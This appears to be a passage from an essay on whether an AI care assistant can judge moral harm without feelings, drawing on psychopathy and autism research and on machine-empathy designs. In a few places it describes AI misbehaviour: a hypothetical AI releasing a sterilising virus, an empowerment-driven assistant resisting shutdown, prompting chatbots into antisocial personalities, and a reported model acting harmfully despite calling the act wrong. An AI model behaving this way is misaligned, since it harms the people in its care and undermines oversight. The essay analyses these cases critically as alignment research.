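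Blair's psychopaths did not make this distinction, and they were less likely than other people to mention the victim's welfare. But as the philosopher Neil Levy (2013) explains in *Psychopaths and blame*, they made the opposite mistake from the one we would expect. Someone who thinks hitting is merely against the rules should say it would be fine if a teacher allowed it. The psychopaths tended to say that talking would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it. Blair explained this by suggesting that his subjects, who were all in custody, wanted to seem reformed. He also tested only a small number of people.

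Later researchers have only partly reproduced his results. Dolan and Fullam tested 115 boys aged 13 to 18 in secure institutions in north-west England, all diagnosed with conduct disorder, which involves persistent and serious misbehaviour. Under the ordinary rules, boys with high psychopathy scores distinguished moral from conventional acts as well as the others did. When the teacher permitted the acts, they distinguished less between the two than boys with medium scores did. The summary of the results includes no such difference between boys with high and low scores, though we would expect that gap to be the largest if psychopathy were the cause.

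In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove prisoners' incentive to seem reformed. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them that half were wrong whatever the rules said, so condemning everything would no longer make a good impression. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts.

Levy objects that Blair had asked people what they themselves thought was wrong, while the new test in effect asked what most people think is wrong. An anthropologist can answer the second question about a society whose morality he rejects. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the prisoners' answers, which makes sense if they were working out how other people use the word "wrong". Total psychopathy scores made no difference, but prisoners with higher scores on the emotional part of the checklist did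 worse.

Levy's objection applies at least as well to a language model, which has learned from text how people use moral words. If such a model outputs "It would be wrong to humiliate Omar," it may have learned only that people would say this.

Across all the research, psychopaths' deficit in moral judgement looks small. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined the results of earlier studies. According to the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, it covered 23 studies with 4,376 participants, and the differences were too unreliable to support the popular belief that psychopaths have no moral sense. Writing about his book *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) also says that people with the diagnosis do not reliably lack empathy.

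People with psychopathic traits may still have a deficit in the kind of judgement that matters most to Omar. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* points out that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, not judgements about causing distress. When the researchers separated emotional distress from physical harm, psychopathic traits did affect people's judgements. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some Americans whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ from others both in what they condemn and in what they think society condemns.

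### Autism and alexithymia

People often describe autism as the reverse of psychopathy, with plenty of concern for others but difficulty reading their minds. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued from this contrast in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002). Many autistic people find it hard to imagine what others think and feel, yet they take morality very seriously and often work out by explicit reasoning how they should treat people. Psychopaths may easily see what others want but take no interest in how they should treat them. Kennett concluded that a moral agent needs empathy less than it needs a concern to find out what there is reason to do, and to do it. Blair's own test gives her some support. In 1996, he found that autistic children distinguished moral from conventional rules, even those who failed tests of understanding other people's beliefs.

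The trouble with Kennett's argument is that someone who finds feelings hard to read may still care about them a great deal. An autistic neighbour might not notice Omar's embarrassment but be very upset to learn of it. He would then be acting from ordinary concern, so he would not be an example of morality without it.

Autism also often occurs with alexithymia, difficulty identifying one's own emotions, though many autistic people do not have it and some non-autistic people do. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) scanned the brains of autistic and non-autistic people while someone close to them received painful shocks. Weaker responses in the insula, one of the regions that the patients without pain also used, were associated with alexithymia rather than autism. Alexithymia may therefore partly explain earlier reports that autistic people lack empathy.

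Autism and alexithymia seem to affect moral judgements in opposite ways. In *A multimodal investigation of moral decision making in harmful contexts*, Patil (2016) gave autistic adults dilemmas about harming one person to save several. Autistic traits were associated with more personal distress and less willingness to do the harm, while alexithymic traits were associated with less concern for others and more willingness. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the autistic adults' answers were much like other people's.

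Rebecca Brewer and colleagues (2015) came closest to testing people who judge without consulting their own feelings. They asked participants how acceptable it would be to make remarks that would cause a listener to feel an emotion such as fear. Non-autistic people's answers varied with their level of alexithymia, but autistic people's did not, which suggests that the autistic participants were not basing their judgements on emotion. Yet being autistic did not by itself predict how acceptable people found the remarks.

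This is the most hopeful result for the assistant, because it suggests there is more than one way to reach an ordinary moral judgment about hurting someone's feelings. But everyone in the study had feelings, and the autistic participants may have learned their rules partly from being frightened or hurt themselves.

A psychopath wants money, excitement or status, and other people's feelings don't restrain him. The assistant has no such wants unless its training gave it some. Prinz also suggests that psychopaths learn morality badly because they feel little fear or sadness, so punishment and a parent's coldness hardly affect them. A program can learn from corrections even if they don't hurt. So even if psychopaths did lack moral understanding, the reason might not apply to a machine without feelings.

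### The artificial psychopath

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) nevertheless warn that engineers are on the way to building sociopathic robots. They say that work on artificial empathy has focused on understanding emotions and acting sympathetically, and has overlooked affect. Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021), in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, write that "All machines by default are psychopaths." They imagine an AI that calculates a 60% chance of human extinction if the population keeps growing, so it releases a virus that makes half of humanity sterile. Most people would be appalled, and Gonier and colleagues think this is because they would imagine it happening to themselves and their families.

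This AI's fault may not be a lack of feeling. It might have looked for another solution if it had forecast the grief of everyone who wanted children and counted that grief heavily. A person who felt intensely for the victims of extinction might also release the virus.

Crable argues in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that human sociopaths also learn to work out other people's emotions intellectually and respond suitably, but this hardly stops them from doing harm. They at least fear what may happen to themselves, while an AI fears nothing. So a machine that predicted Omar's humiliation and spoke to him in a sympathetic voice might be no safer than a swindler who did the same.

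This is a good argument against relying on prediction and good manners, but it does not show that the missing element is feeling. Crable also describes the work of Roshni Lulla, a psychology doctoral student who tries to make chatbots adopt antisocial personalities. A little prompting is enough to do this, whereas prompts to be extremely kind only make them neutral. The prompt presumably does not change how much a chatbot feels. If so, a lack of feeling cannot explain why it behaves worse with the antisocial prompt, and something other than feeling might make it behave better.

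### Giving a machine something to lose

Damasio, the neurologist who described Elliot, co-wrote the 2023 warning. According to Crable, Damasio thinks an empathic AI has to act as though whatever harms or helps other people were happening to it. In 2019, he and Kingson Man proposed giving machines a kind of vulnerability. A program would treat certain internal variables as its own health and try to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance, and good ones would restore it.

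Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, also want robots to have values of their own, based on a simulated physiology with its own hormones. Such a robot would learn morality by dealing with people and watching them. If it saw one person hit another and heard the victim cry out, it should come to connect the blow with the cry, hold the attacker responsible and perhaps step in. Their model of emotion starts from four quantities, and the overall valence is

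V = hope − fear + relief − frustration

Hope is the expectation of something good, and fear is the expectation of something bad. Relief comes when an expected bad thing does not happen, and frustration when an expected good thing does not. Pride is the hope of praise or some other social reward, and shame is the fear of blame. If the assistant expected praise of 0.2 and blame of 0.6 for calling Lena, V would be −0.4, so it would be less inclined to call.

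This would give the robot a motive, but the motive would depend on what other people will do to it. If nobody could find out that the robot had caused Omar's distress, it would have no blame to avoid. Balkenius and colleagues intend the robot to internalise people's reactions, much as children do, so that it would presumably mind hurting Omar even when nobody was watching. The formula does not ensure that the robot will internalise them.

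Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to derive care for others from mortality. An agent is mortal, in their sense, if it can enter a state from which it will never recover. To stay out of such states for as long as possible, it should keep many different futures within its reach. They call this capacity to influence the variety of future states empowerment. Researchers usually define it as

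empowerment = maximum over p(a) of I(A; S′)

where A is the agent's action, S′ is the state that follows, p(a) is how often the agent takes each action, and I is how much information A and S′ carry about each other. An agent with four actions that reliably lead to four different states has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A dead agent has 0 bits, because whatever it tries, the result is the same.

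Other agents matter to an agent because they can expand or limit what it can do in the future. Two agents that cooperate can often reach more states than either could alone, so an agent that plans far enough ahead has a reason to keep its partners healthy and capable. It may even begin to treat a reliable partner as part of itself.

But Omar is 81 and ill, and can probably do little for a machine's future. An assistant that cared for people because they expanded its options might care least about patients like him, who most need its help. It would also have a drive to preserve itself, as the 2025 paper acknowledges, so it might resist when Omar tried to unplug it. The paper proposes a framework for experiments but has no results yet. And if a machine felt its vulnerability, Scheutz's worry that it might suffer would apply again.

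### Can a designed objective supply the motive?

An engineer could skip the simulated body and make Omar's feelings count directly. As the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn explains in *Artificial Moral Agents*, the standard theory of action, which goes back to David Hume, says that a reason for acting combines a belief with a pro-attitude, such as a desire. The prediction that a call will humiliate Omar supplies only the belief. An objective could supply something that works like the desire, much as a chess program plays to win without longing for victory. Suppose the assistant scores each option as

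score = benefit to health − w × expected humiliation

In an earlier example, the assistant expected Omar's humiliation to be 0.71 if it called Lena and 0.27 if it talked to him first. Suppose the benefits to his health are 5 and 3 respectively, and the assistant subtracts w times his expected humiliation from each. If w is 0, it calls Lena, and its forecast of his humiliation makes no difference. If w is more than about 4.5, it talks to Omar first. If w is negative, it treats his humiliation as an advantage. The assistant makes the same forecasts in all three cases and feels nothing in any of them, but it has something like concern for Omar only if w is positive.

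Damasio's internal variables are a designed objective too. A designer has to decide which actions upset the machine's balance, and could just as well penalise those actions directly. A simulated body might help a robot learn or look after itself, but it would not make the robot treat Omar better unless the designer also made Omar's suffering affect that body.

The harder problem is that nobody can set w directly in a language model. Whatever motives it has come from training, and training that rewards approval can produce flattery instead of concern. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model took a harmful action no less often when told that it would affect a real person, though the model often called the action harmful when asked separately. So asking the assistant whether it would be wrong to humiliate Omar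 is a poor way to find out whether it will humiliate him.

A developer could learn more by varying the forecast and watching what the assistant does. The many test cases would differ only in how badly the patient would take a call, and in some of them nobody would ever know what the assistant had done. If it called just as often when the patient would be devastated, its stated concern would not be affecting its decision to call. Even an assistant that passed might fail in a new situation. The psychologist Jonas Kaplan, whom Crable quotes, points out that a model flexible enough to do good things nobody anticipated can also do bad ones.

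People with feelings fail such tests too. Gonier and colleagues mention an experiment by John Darley, in which seminary students on their way to give a talk passed someone who seemed to need help. About 63% of those with time to spare offered help, but only 10% of those in a hurry did, although some were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan.

An objective cannot give Omar everything he might want. Zaki reports that people feel closer to helpers who experience and show empathy than to those who help without much emotion. The assistant could protect Omar from a humiliating call without feeling anything, but if he wanted someone to feel sorry for him, he would have to talk to Lena or a friend.

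### Who is to blame?

Misselhorn thinks that a machine without feelings can be a moral agent, though only a limited one. She starts from a classification by the philosopher James Moor. A watch that reminds its owner of appointments has moral effects, and a cash machine has some of its makers' values built in, but neither decides anything. An explicit ethical agent, in Moor's terms, recognises morally relevant facts and bases decisions on them, as a chess program chooses moves based on the positions of the pieces. Full ethical agents, so far only humans, also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are really about things).

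Misselhorn thinks quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are enough for an explicit agent. These are internal states that function like beliefs and desires but without consciousness. The assistant's forecast for Omar could be a quasi-belief, and the weight it gives to his humiliation could be part of a quasi-desire. She accepts that something is missing, because moral emotions involve consciousness and engineers can model only what such emotions do.

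Misselhorn would still use such agents in the care of the elderly. She suggests a system that learns a user's values, such as how they weigh privacy against health, and acts on them like a moral prosthesis. This might suit Omar, who can make his own decisions. She would not give it to someone who could no longer make basic decisions, or use it on anyone against their will.

Like the Andersons, she does not hold such a system morally responsible for what it does, because it lacks free will and intentionality. Levy reaches a similar conclusion about psychopaths by a different argument. He thinks how much we should blame someone depends on what they intended and understood. Someone who knows that hurting people is against the rules, but does not appreciate what it is for a person to suffer, cannot fully intend that kind of harm, so they deserve much less blame for it. An assistant that represents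 Omar's humiliation only as the number 0.71 presumably appreciates suffering even less.

If the assistant is not to blame, perhaps nobody is. Misselhorn describes how the philosopher Robert Sparrow raised this problem for autonomous weapons. A responsibility gap exists if nobody programmed the machine to do wrong, could have foreseen that it would, or had control over it at the time. An assistant that predicts feelings should leave less of a gap than a weapon does. If its records show that it predicted that its action would humiliate Omar, its makers can hardly say that nobody could have foreseen it.

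The makers might try to shift responsibility to a nurse by having her approve every call. But she may know only what the assistant has told her, and may have little time to question it. Misselhorn thinks it unfair to make users take full responsibility by pressing a button, when the programmers bear at least part of it and perhaps most. If the call humiliates Omar, the assistant can say it is sorry and become less likely to do it again, but it cannot feel guilty. An apology from someone who can feel guilty would have to come from the people who built the assistant or decided to install it.
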